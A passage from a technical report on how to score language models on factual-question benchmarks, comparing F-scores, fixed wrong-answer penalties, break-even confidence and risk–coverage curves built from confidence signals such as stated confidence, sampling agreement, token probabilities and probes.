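| Claude Opus 4 | 28.3% | 19.2% | 35.5% | 16.3% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.2% | 27.8% | 96.9% | 69.1% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 24.6% | 17.3% | 40.4% | 23.1% | 12.3% |
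| o4-mini | 23.4% | 23.0% | 96.5% | 73.5% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.7% | 12.5% | 33.9% | 21.4% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 14.4% | 10.2% | 42.2% | 32.0% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.1% | 10.2% | 84.0% | 73.8% | 5.6% |

Eight of the models answered more than 90% of the questions, and their F-scores are within 1.5 points of their accuracy. The two scores differ widely only for models that abstain often. For example, Claude Opus 4 ranks ninth on accuracy and seventh on F-score.

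Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are only 0.1 points apart on F, far too little to separate them on 1,000 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 8.6 percentage points more of the questions correctly and 52.8 points more incorrectly. These differences nearly cancel in the F-score, even though they amount to about six extra wrong answers for each extra right one. Someone looking for ideas to check might accept the extra errors, but someone using the answers unchecked probably wouldn't.

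The last column shows how much the standard varies between models. If Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite each had a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, answering would lower Gemini 2.5 Pro's expected F-score and raise Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's. By the formula for L, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.39 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.06 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

F-scores on the two versions of SimpleQA were almost the same on average, but some models' scores changed. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 3.5 and 4.4 points lower on the new version, and o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher. All four differences were statistically significant. When Haas and colleagues had to choose between similar questions, they favoured ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong, which may partly explain the lower scores for GPT-4o and the two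 Claude models.

The highest score here has since been beaten. In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It called these figures accuracy rather than F-scores, but the two are very close for models that rarely abstain. At 98% coverage, an accuracy of 72.1% gives an F-score of 72.8%. Newer models have come out since, and may have scored higher. These scores are for models without web search, because web search makes the test almost trivial.

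Epoch AI prefers plain accuracy for SimpleQA because it finds accuracy easier to interpret. The choice matters little in its tests, where models are told to guess and rarely abstain. When a model abstains on less than 1% of questions, its F-score is higher than its accuracy by at most about 0.5% of the accuracy value.

### The case for the F-score

Wei and colleagues argue that a single number can be very useful even if it is imperfect, and F has some advantages over other single numbers. Ranking models by C / A would let a model win by answering only a few easy questions. F prevents this because C can't exceed A, so F can't exceed 2A / (1 + A). A model that answers 5% of the questions can't score above 9.5%, even if all its answers are right.

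In Zhang and colleagues' invented example, one model answers 5% of the questions and has an F-score of 9.4%, while the other answers 80% and has an F-score of 80%. Most people would prefer the second model despite its higher risk, unless they could tolerate almost no errors.

F also corrects some of accuracy's bias towards guessing, as the results for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini show, without requiring anyone to decide how bad a wrong answer is. Wei and colleagues say a fixed penalty for wrong answers would avoid F's loophole, but they acknowledge that its size would be somewhat arbitrary. A benchmark designer who doesn't know how people will use a model may reasonably want to avoid choosing a penalty.

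But the F-score contains an arbitrary choice of its own, because it gives precision and recall equal weight. F1 is one member of a family of scores in which a number called β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. In the notation used here, the general formula is:

F_β = (1 + β²) × C / (β² + A)

With β = 1, this is SimpleQA's F-score. A larger β makes the ranking more like a ranking by accuracy, and a smaller β makes it more like a ranking by C / A. Search engineers also commonly use β = 2 and β = 0.5.

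The near-tie between Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash depends on the choice of β. With β = 2, Gemini 2.5 Flash leads by 28.0% to 22.0%, and with β = 0.5, Claude Opus 4 leads by 39.7% to 28.5%. The reversal between GPT-5-mini and o4-mini also depends on β, since o4-mini is ahead again with β = 2, by 20.7% to 18.3%. Choosing β is at least as arbitrary as choosing a penalty, and its effect is harder to explain to someone who wants to know how much a wrong answer counts against a model.

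With the standard choice of β = 1, the F-score also never penalizes a wrong answer more than it rewards a right one. The implied penalty reaches 1 only for a perfect model, and for the models in the table it is at most 0.39. In medicine or law, where a confident false answer can be much worse than no answer, even a penalty of 1 may be too small.

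## Scores with a fixed penalty for wrong answers

The alternative to the F-score that Wei and colleagues suggest is to fix the penalty L in advance and apply it to every model. The average score per question is then:

S = C − L × I

### The break-even confidence

Suppose a model's best answer has probability p of being right. If it answers, it gains 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p, so its expected score is p − L(1 − p). If it abstains, it gets 0. Answering is therefore better when p − L(1 − p) > 0, which rearranges to:

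p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even confidence, t. It depends only on the penalty, so whether a guess with a 20% chance of being right is worth making doesn't depend on how well the model does on the other questions.

These scores rely on a rule that C. K. Chow showed in 1970 to be optimal. A recognition system with known penalties should reject a case whenever the probability of its most likely label is below a threshold, and the penalties alone determine that threshold.

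The table shows t for four penalties and the scores that four of the 2024 SimpleQA results would get under each. Scores are in points per 100 questions, calculated from the shares that Wei and colleagues published.

| Penalty (L) | Break-even (t) | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 38.2 | 42.7 | 28.9 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −22.6 | −5.4 | −7.2 | −13.6 |
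| 3 | 0.75 | −144.2 | −101.6 | −79.4 | −52.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −509.0 | −390.2 | −296.0 | −168.0 |

When the penalty L is 0, the score is plain accuracy. As L rises, the order of the four models almost reverses. Claude 3 Sonnet, which abstained on 75% of the questions, moves from last to first.

A model that never answered would score 0 and beat all four models at any of the three positive penalties. A model scores above zero only if its accuracy on attempted questions, C / A, is higher than t. Wei and colleagues note that with L = 9 this means getting at least 90% of attempted questions right, which none of their models did.

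When a model's score is negative, withholding answers at random raises the score. If GPT-4o withheld a random half of its answers, its score at L = 1 would rise from −22.6 to −11.3. A higher penalty score therefore does not prove that a model is better at recognising its own mistakes.

### Parallel lines in the coverage–correct plane

Since I = A − C, we can rewrite the score in terms of the two axes of the coverage–correct plane:

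C = S / (1 + L) + t × A

For a fixed penalty, all points with the same score lie on a straight line with slope t. Lines for different scores are parallel, unlike lines of equal F-score, which fan out from a single point. If a model answers another 10% of the questions, it has to get a fraction t of them right to keep the same score, which is half of them when L = 1.

The lines are horizontal when the penalty L is 0 and get steeper as L rises. When L is very large, they are nearly parallel to the diagonal C = A, and the ranking depends almost entirely on how many wrong answers each model gives.

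### What an abstention is worth

Adding L to every question's score and then dividing by 1 + L doesn't change how models rank. After this rescaling, a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer 0, and an abstention L / (1 + L), which is t. The average becomes:

C + t × (1 − A)

So a penalty for errors is equivalent to part credit for abstaining, and the break-even confidence is the amount of credit.

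Zhang and colleagues argue that any single score over all questions must assign abstentions a value relative to right and wrong answers. Accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer. The incorrect rate counts it as a right answer, because neither raises the rate. Correct minus incorrect puts it midway between the two. The value of an abstention can be calculated the same way for the F-score and for accuracy among attempted questions, but it then varies from model to model.

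| Score | Value of an abstention (wrong = 0, right = 1) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, C | 0 |
| F-score | Half the model's own F-score |
| Correct minus incorrect, C − I | 0.5 |
| Accuracy among attempted questions, C / A | The model's own C / A |
| Incorrect rate, I (lower is better) | 1 |

The entry for C / A follows from how that score ignores abstentions. Leaving questions out of an average has the same effect as giving each of them the average of the rest, so a model that gets 95% of its attempted questions right is in effect credited with 0.95 for every question it skips.

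Developers also use these values in training. TruthRL, one of the training methods that Zhang and colleagues test, gives a model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. This reward is the same as the penalty score with L = 1.

### The penalty at which two models tie

Two operating points have the same score when they lie on the same line of slope t. For points (A₁, C₁) and (A₂, C₂), this happens when:

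t = (C₁ − C₂) / (A₁ − A₂)

Two models therefore tie when the break-even confidence equals the slope of the line joining their points. The corresponding penalty is the difference in their correct rates divided by the difference in their incorrect rates. The model with fewer wrong answers scores higher if the penalty is above this value, and the model with more right answers scores higher if it is below.

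The table applies the rule to four pairs of models from the SimpleQA results, using only published shares. In each pair, the model that answers more questions comes first.

| Pair | Extra correct | Extra coverage | t at the tie | L at the tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 | 34.0 | 27% | 0.38 |
| o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.8 | 25.8 | 53% | 1.15 |
| o4-mini and GPT-5-mini (question only) | 4.6 | 60.6 | 8% | 0.08 |
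| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 | 8.6 | 61.4 | 14% | 0.16 |

If a correct answer earns one point, GPT-4o scores higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.38 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher when the penalty is larger. o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but a penalty of only 0.1 points is enough to put GPT-5-mini ahead.

The last pair, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, almost tied on F-score in the SimpleQA Verified results. With a fixed penalty, they tie at 0.16, which is also the penalty implied by an F-score of about 28%. They therefore almost tied because of how heavily the F-score happens to penalize errors at that level of performance. With L = 1, Claude Opus 4 scores 2.9 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores −41.3.

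### When the penalty doesn't matter

Some pairs never tie. One operating point dominates another if it has at least as many correct answers and no more incorrect ones, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. The difference between their scores is:

S₁ − S₂ = (C₁ − C₂) + L × (I₂ − I₁)

If the first point dominates, neither bracket is negative, so no penalty can put the second point ahead. o1-preview dominates GPT-4o because it gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The line between their points slopes downwards, so a tie would require a negative t, which no penalty of zero or more can give.

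A slope above 1 also means that the model that answers more questions dominates the other. The share of questions o1-preview answered was 19.3 percentage points higher than o1-mini's, and the share it answered correctly was 34.6 points higher, so it gave fewer wrong answers despite answering more often.

Only o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Sonnet are not dominated by another of the eight models that Wei and colleagues tested. Based on the published shares of correct and wrong answers, o1-preview has the highest score for penalties up to 1.15, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for penalties between 1.15 and 1.38, and Claude 3 Sonnet above that. But o1-preview's score is negative for penalties above 0.89, and so are the other seven scores, so a user would do better using none of the models.

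This kind of dominance applies only to the coverages at which the models ran.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis built a test around the L = 1 score. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place (24.8). Models answer without web access or other tools.

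The prompt asks the model to answer only if it is confident and explains that abstaining is better than a wrong answer, so the resulting coverages are not native ones. A model might also take "confident" to mean 90% sure, although with a penalty of L = 1 it should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure.

The grader, another language model, has an extra category for partially correct answers, such as "25" for the coal coke question. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unanswered questions, the Omniscience Index is:

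100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

This score is C − I, on a scale from −100 to 100. Partial answers score 0, the same as abstentions, even though the model attempted the question.

At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that always abstained would have ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation of the index, but say that it rarely matters in practice because even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. The high rank for abstaining also follows from the choice of penalty. If a wrong answer really did as much harm as a right one did good, always abstaining would have been better than using any of the other 33 models on these questions.

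Anthropic's system cards, which it publishes alongside new models, also give a net score for tests of factual knowledge, equal to the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones.

### The hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis also reports what it calls a hallucination rate, i / (p + i + a). The denominator is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it skipped. In this report's notation, the rate is I / (1 − C), which differs from both the incorrect rate, I, and the risk, I / A.

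The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. Used alone, it favors models that abstain often. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the original question set in September 2026, at 1%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. It is a very small model and probably achieved that rate by declining to answer nearly every question.

The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 40% of the questions right and 10% wrong, and skips the other half. Its hallucination rate is 10 / 60, or 17%. If it then learns the answers to most of the questions it skipped, it might get 80% right and 10% wrong. The new version dominates the old one, but its hallucination rate is 10 / 20, or 50%.

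### Similar accuracy, different errors

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, and renamed the index the Net Score. It removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had already published, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

Each incorrect rate in the table is calculated as the correct rate minus the net score. The correct rate for Gemini 4 Carbon and the hallucination rates for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Fable 5.1 are also calculated. All of these values are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

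| Model | Version | Correct (C) | Incorrect (I) | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 56% | 40% | 16 | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1 | 55% | 22% | 33 | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 54 | 11% |

The clearest case is a pair of Google models that Artificial Analysis listed together in March 2026. Compared with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered one percentage point fewer of the questions correctly and about 18 points fewer incorrectly. The older model ranks higher by accuracy, but the newer one has twice the net score.

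GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model when it came out in April 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently and costs 20 percent more* called its 86% hallucination rate a weakness. Artificial Analysis ranked it third on net score, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7.

The newest results also rank models differently by accuracy and net score. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy but only the third-highest net score. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score because it gives so few wrong answers, although its accuracy is about 9 points lower than Claude Fable 5.1's. Google was offering Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users when Artificial Analysis (2026) reported the model's results in late October.

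### Is the penalty arbitrary?

Wei and colleagues accept that the choice of penalty is somewhat arbitrary, and they recommend the score to people who are willing to set a penalty for their own use. Jackson and colleagues chose a penalty of 1 to match the reward for a right answer, but a wrong answer may not do exactly as much harm as a right one does good.

The choice of penalty affects which model ranks first. By the tie rule, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon would have equal scores at a penalty of about half a point. Someone collecting leads that are easy to check might set the penalty at 0.2, and should then prefer Claude Fable 5.1. At a penalty of 9, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 17 and Claude Fable 5.1 about −130.

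Defenders of a fixed penalty usually argue that a score without a stated penalty still has an implicit one. Accuracy has a penalty of zero, which is also a choice and is hard to defend for most uses of a factual answer. The F-score's penalty rises with the model's own performance.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, has a stranger one. Because it gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a 10% weight and one minus the hallucination rate, H, a 5% weight, these parts of the index rise and fall with 2C − H. An extra right answer raises C, but it also shrinks the denominator of H, which pushes H up. Taking both effects into account, answering one more question raises the index only if the chance of being right is above:

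1 / (3 − 2C − H)

For a model that has answered almost nothing, another answer raises the score if it is more than 33% likely to be right, which is equivalent to a penalty of 0.5. This threshold is about 58% for Gemini 4 Carbon, equivalent to a penalty of 1.4. It is close to 100% for Claude Fable 5.1, so even an answer certain to be right would barely raise its score.

Beyond that point, the index can penalise right answers. Suppose a hypothetical model gets 80% of the questions right and 15% wrong, and skips 5%. It earns 8 points for accuracy and 1.25 for avoiding hallucinations, for a total of 9.25. If it then answers the skipped questions and gets them all right, it earns 8.5 points for accuracy, but its hallucination rate rises to 100%, so it earns nothing for avoiding hallucinations and its total falls to 8.5. A score with a fixed penalty never ranks a dominating model lower.

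The reply is right that no single score is neutral and that a visible penalty is easier to dispute than a hidden one, but it doesn't justify any particular value of L. Publishing C and I separately answers the objection better, because readers can then apply their own penalty. They rarely need an exact value. To choose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, they only need to decide whether the penalty for a wrong answer should be more or less than 0.38 of the credit for a right one. To choose between GPT-4o and o1-preview, they don't need a penalty at all.

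A harder problem is that a penalty score measures each model only at the coverage it had. GPT-4o's score of −509 at L = 9 comes from answering 99% of the questions. If it had given only its most confident answers, it might have scored above zero.

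## How a full curve is drawn from one model

A tester has to sort GPT-4o's answers by confidence to find out how it would do if it gave only the most confident ones. The tester can then calculate the model's results at every coverage, not just the one that resulted from its own abstentions.

### The procedure

The steps are the same for any test with right and wrong answers:

1. Get an answer to every question and grade it.
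2. Attach a confidence score to each answer, without using the reference answers.
3. Sort the answers from the highest score to the lowest.
4. Start with the acceptance threshold above the highest score, so that the system withholds everything. Then lower it, which releases the answers in order.
5. Record the coverage and the risk at each threshold.

Only the threshold changes, so the model needs to answer the test just once. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, generate one answer per question with random sampling switched off. Some of their confidence scores need extra answers from the model, but these affect only the score, not the original answer.

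When correct answers are plotted against coverage, the curve starts at the origin. Each right answer moves it up and to the right by equal amounts, and each wrong answer moves it only to the right. The curve therefore never falls and is never steeper than the diagonal.

### Model X

The hypothetical Model X answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 50 right. Its answers are sorted by confidence score, highest first, into five blocks of 20, which contain 19, 15, 9, 5 and 2 correct answers. The table shows the running totals as the confidence threshold falls.

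| Right in the new block | Coverage (A) | Correct (C) | Incorrect (I) | Risk (I / A) | F | Break-even (F / 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 20% | 19% | 1% | 5.0% | 31.7% | 15.8% |
| 15 of 20 | 40% | 34% | 6% | 15.0% | 48.6% | 24.3% |
| 9 of 20 | 60% | 43% | 17% | 28.3% | 53.8% | 26.9% |
| 5 of 20 | 80% | 48% | 32% | 40.0% | 53.3% | 26.7% |
| 2 of 20 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |

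Risk is an average over all the answers released so far, so it understates how unreliable the newest ones are. At 60% coverage the risk is 28.3%, but 11 of the 20 answers added after 40% coverage were wrong. Someone deciding whether to go from 40% to 60% coverage should look at those 20 answers.

The F-score peaks at 60% coverage because the fourth block's accuracy of 25% is just below the break-even of F / 2, or 26.9%. With a fixed penalty of L = 1, the best of these stopping points is 40% coverage, where the model scores 28 points, compared with 26 at 60%.

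The same 50 right and 50 wrong answers could produce very different curves. If the confidence score were random, the risk would be about 50% at every coverage. A perfect score would rank every right answer above every wrong one, so the risk would be zero up to 50% coverage and then climb. At 40% coverage, Model X would have about 20 right answers with the random score, 34 with the score in the table and 40 with the perfect one. All the curves meet at full coverage because the order doesn't matter there.

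Withholding more answers doesn't always lower the risk. *Knowing When Not to Answer* proves that the risk falls if the confidence score ranks answers by their chance of being right, but real scores don't always rank them that way. In its tests on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, the score came from a separate model that compared claims with the evidence. A system built on the language model FLAN-T5 had a risk of 44% when it answered everything (calculated from its accuracy), 45.1% at 90% coverage and 46.3% at 80%. The other five language models also had a higher risk at 80% coverage than at 100%, by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points. Some of those differences may be noise, but the answers with the lowest confidence scores were evidently not the ones most likely to be wrong.

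### Where the confidence score comes from

Researchers use five main kinds of confidence score, which differ in cost and in the access to the model that they need.

| Confidence score | How to get it | Extra cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | Ask the model how sure it is | A few words, or one short extra request | Text output |
| Agreement across samples | Ask the same question several times and compare the answers | Several full answers per question | Text output |
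| Token probabilities | Average the log-probabilities of the words or word pieces in the answer | Almost none | Token probabilities |
| The model's judgement of its own answer, or P(True) | Show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and take the probability of "true" | One short extra request | Token probabilities |
| Probe | Train a small classifier on the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is right | Graded answers for training, then almost none | Internal activations |

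Many confidence methods can't be used on commercial models because they need access that the companies don't provide. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested 27 methods, and only 11 work from text output alone. It treats the other 16 as limited to open models, but some companies provide token probabilities, so methods that need only those can also be used on their models. For example, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) calculated P(True) for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini. Probes do need a model whose internal activations the tester can read.

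Stated percentages are the easiest to collect. Wei and colleagues asked models to give a best guess and a confidence score from 0% to 100% in the same reply. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) instead shows the model its own full response in a second request and asks for a number from 0 to 100. Wei and colleagues found that answers with higher stated confidence were more often right, but the models were consistently overconfident.

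If a model's stated confidence is always 20 points too high, the tester can raise the threshold by 20 points and release the same answers, so overconfidence alone doesn't distort the curve. Identical scores are a bigger problem, because no threshold can separate answers that share one. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. On the same questions, probes were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

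Agreement across samples assumes that a model's answers tend to vary less when they are correct. Wei and colleagues asked a model each question 100 times and found that the more often the most common answer appeared, the more likely it was to be right. For o1-preview, an answer's frequency roughly matched its accuracy. The method can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time, and generating 100 answers per question takes a lot of compute.

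Simple text matching also treats "NYC" and "New York City" as different answers. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers by meaning. Zhang and colleagues draw ten extra answers and put two in the same group only if each implies the other. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is the sum of −p × log p over all the groups. It is 0 if all ten answers agree, 0.50 if they split eight to two, and 2.30 if they all differ. The confidence score is minus the entropy, so more agreement gives a higher score.

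Token probabilities take almost no extra compute because the model calculates them anyway. Zhang and colleagues average them over the final answer and leave out the reasoning before it. But a model may split probability between two ways of phrasing the same fact, which lowers the probability of each even when the model's confidence in the fact is high.

P(True) is based on whether the model judges the answer to be true, rather than on its wording. It is the probability the model assigns to "true" divided by the total it assigns to "true" and "false". The order of the options can affect the result, so Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the two results.

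Zhang and colleagues' probe is a logistic regression that predicts whether a response is correct from the model's activations at the response's last token. They removed training questions that also appeared in the test. The probe adds very little computation to each answer, but someone has to grade thousands of training answers first.

None of these scores has been consistently best in comparisons. Across nine combinations of model and factual test, Zhang and colleagues found that 59% of the answers withheld using token probabilities were wrong, compared with 85% for semantic entropy at the same coverage. In mathematics the gap can disappear. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different scores predict which problems the small model Qwen3-4B can solve. The lowest token probability in a single answer reached 0.76 (on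 a scale up to 1), agreement between five answers 0.78, and semantic entropy over five answers 0.75. Training-free scores computed from the question before the model had answered it reached at most 0.57, which suggests that producing an answer first is usually worth the extra computation.

The best score also varies by model. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence was the most accurate for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, while probes were generally the most accurate for two others. The paper compared how accurate the probabilities were, which matters less for a curve than whether they put the answers in the right order.

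Even for a single model, the confidence signal that correlates best with correctness may not give the best risk–coverage curve. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found that, on 50 graduate-level science questions, agreement across samples correlated most strongly with correctness, but stated confidence gave the best curve. Its average risk across coverages was 0.30, compared with 0.44 for agreement. Neither result is reliable with so few questions.

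### One model, several curves

A risk–coverage curve depends on both the model and its confidence score. For example, Zhang and colleagues tested the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. At 14.7% coverage, the model's risk was 19.8% with semantic entropy and 28.2% with a probe. Both scores ranked the same answers, so the difference came only from the order. At about 51% coverage, the two risks were less than one percentage point apart.

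Which confidence score works better can also change when the model changes. After Zhang and colleagues trained the same model further for accuracy, its risk at 14.7% coverage was 36.9% with semantic entropy and 23.8% with a newly fitted probe. Someone who had tested only semantic entropy would have concluded that the training made the model's most confident answers much worse.

When two models use different kinds of confidence score, a gap between their curves could come from either the models or the scores. Using the same kind of score for both doesn't fully solve this, because that kind may suit one model better. Someone choosing a system to use can reasonably give each model the best score available, even if that means a probe for an open model and stated percentages for a closed one. A claim that one model knows more, or judges its own answers better, needs to hold for several kinds of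 score.

How a tester asks for the confidence score can also change the model's answers. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model got 76.4% right (calculated from the published risk) when it had to give an answer, a stated confidence and other details in a structured format. It got 82.4% right when it gave only a letter, the format Ortiz used to collect token probabilities. Ortiz therefore warns against comparing accuracy between the two formats.

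### Uneven steps

Ortiz's results for stated confidence also show that coverage can change unevenly as the threshold changes. The model gave each answer a confidence between 0 and 1, and Ortiz withheld answers with confidence below the threshold.

| Acceptance threshold | Coverage (A) | Answers given | Risk (I / A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 296 | 23.6% |
| 0.54 | 97.3% | 292 | 22.6% |
| 0.71 | 63.7% | 191 | 9.4% |
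| 0.83 | 63.0% | 189 | 9.0% |
| 0.92 | 17.3% | 52 | 1.9% |

Raising the threshold from 0.71 to 0.83 removed two answers. Raising it from 0.83 to 0.92 removed 137, nearly half of the test. The model mostly gave its confidence in round numbers such as 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, and all 189 answers that remained at 0.83 had a confidence of at least 0.9. The 137 answers must therefore have had a confidence of 0.9 or slightly more.

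Ortiz describes the curve as smooth, and the risk does fall steadily from point to point, but a user can't get 40% coverage from the threshold alone. The system would have to release the 52 most confident answers and then roughly half of the 137, chosen at random. Based on the published figures, about 16 of the 137 were wrong, so the risk at 40% coverage would be about 7.5%.

Drawing a straight line between the two neighbouring points on a plot of risk against coverage gives about 5.4% instead. This is too low because risk is a ratio, and it doesn't change linearly as the system releases equally reliable answers. The number of correct answers does, so it is safer to interpolate in the coverage–correct plane.

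The points at the strictest thresholds also depend on few answers. The 1.9% risk at a threshold of 0.92 comes from one error in 52 answers, and a second error would have doubled it. Ortiz left out any point with fewer than 50 answers.

The same threshold can give different coverage on different data. When Ortiz cut the number of video frames from between 15 and 18 to 6, coverage at the 0.71 threshold fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. Ortiz criticises the model because its median stated confidence stayed at 0.9 despite the missing frames. But the risk at that threshold hardly changed (9.4% before, 9.3% after), so a threshold chosen to keep risk below 10% would still have done so. Moon, however, found that after calibration on TriviaQA, a P(True) threshold of 0.75 did worse on PopQA, another factual test, than telling the model to reply with either an answer or "I abstain".

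### Questions the model skips

The procedure assumes that the model answers every question, but many models abstain on some by default. These abstentions have no answer to grade and no confidence score, so the tester has to decide how to handle them.

Suppose Model X, when asked normally, skips the 40 questions in its last two blocks. It answers the other 60, so its native coverage is 60%, and gets 43 right. If it had to answer the 40 it skipped, it would get 7 of them right. Suppose also that another model answers all 100 questions and gets 46 right.

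One option is to prompt the model never to abstain. This gives Model X a full curve, which ends at 50 right answers, ahead of the rival's 46. Moon did this with 12 versions of small open models, which answered between 35% and 61% of 1,000 factual questions correctly. Because such a prompt can also change answers the model would have given anyway, Moon repeated some comparisons using only the answers that stayed the same between prompts, and found that this restriction could change the conclusions.

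Forcing answers also discards the information in the model's decision to abstain. A tester can keep that information by ranking the skipped questions below all the ones the model chose to answer. The curve then passes through the native operating point before continuing with the forced answers. Model X still ends at 50, but its results below 60% coverage come only from answers it gave without being forced.

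Ranking skipped questions last is fair if the model skips the questions it is least likely to get right. GPT-5-mini came close to this on SimpleQA, where it got only about 9% of its skipped questions right when forced to answer them. Moon's evidence is mixed. With prompts that stated a scoring rule, the questions the models skipped included about 7 more per 100 that they got right when forced to answer than the same number of questions chosen by P(True). They included about 6 fewer per 100 than questions chosen by the models' own estimates, made before answering, of whether they knew the answer, though that difference could be chance. If a model skips questions out of general caution, ranking them last makes its curve look worse than it could be.

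A stricter approach is to count every abstention as an error. *JMed48k* (2026), a test based on Japanese medical licensing exams, does this with refusals, unreadable replies and missing outputs, so that a model can't improve its apparent accuracy by skipping hard questions. Model X would then have 43 right answers at full coverage and fall behind the rival. Its curve would be flat from 60% to 100% coverage, as if every forced answer would have been wrong. This makes sense for an exam score but is little help in estimating what the model could do at higher coverage.

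The last option is to stop the curve at native coverage. Zhang and colleagues point out that a confidence threshold can only remove answers, so a model that abstains by itself, including one trained to do so, has only a partial curve. Model X and its rival could then be compared only at coverages up to 60%. Ortiz's curve also stops just short of 100% because four of the 300 replies had no usable answer or confidence. If a model answers only 35% of the questions, this approach leaves most of the coverage range empty.

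Some researchers avoid the problem by removing questions from the test. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compares scoring methods only on questions with a valid answer. Zhang and colleagues keep only the questions on which every method produced usable output. They argue that a garbled reply has no meaningful confidence score, and that counting such replies as errors would have made their own method look better than it was, because most came from the models it was compared with. This works well for formatting failures, but if a tester dropped every question that any model had declined, only the questions that every model answered would remain, and "100% coverage" would refer to an easier test.

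Before making any of these choices, the tester has to decide which replies are abstentions. Moon compared two methods. In one, a language model judged each reply's content, and in the other, a rule looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence. For one version of the open model OLMo 3, the two methods gave average scores that differed by 0.27 points per question when each wrong answer carried a 3-point penalty. Changing about 9% of all replies from wrong answers to abstentions would shift the score by the same amount.

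### What one point leaves open

Most published results give only one operating point per model, with no confidence scores. We can still calculate the limits within which the rest of the curve must lie. Suppose a model has coverage A and correct rate C, and a threshold reduces its coverage to a. The system withholds A − a of the answers. At best these are all wrong, and at worst they are all right, so the new correct rate must lie between:

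max(0, C − (A − a)) and min(C, a)

Lowering GPT-4o's coverage on SimpleQA from 99% to 65% means withholding its answers to another 34% of the questions. The table shows the answers that could remain, calculated from the shares that Wei and colleagues published.

| At 65% coverage | Correct (C) | Risk (I / A) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, withholding only wrong answers | 38.2% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4o, withholding at random | 25.1% | 61.4% |
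| GPT-4o, withholding only right answers | 4.2% | 93.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as tested | 28.9% | 55.5% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result falls inside GPT-4o's range. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet keeps its existing answers, its range at 99% coverage is 28.9% to 62.9%, which includes GPT-4o's 38.2%.

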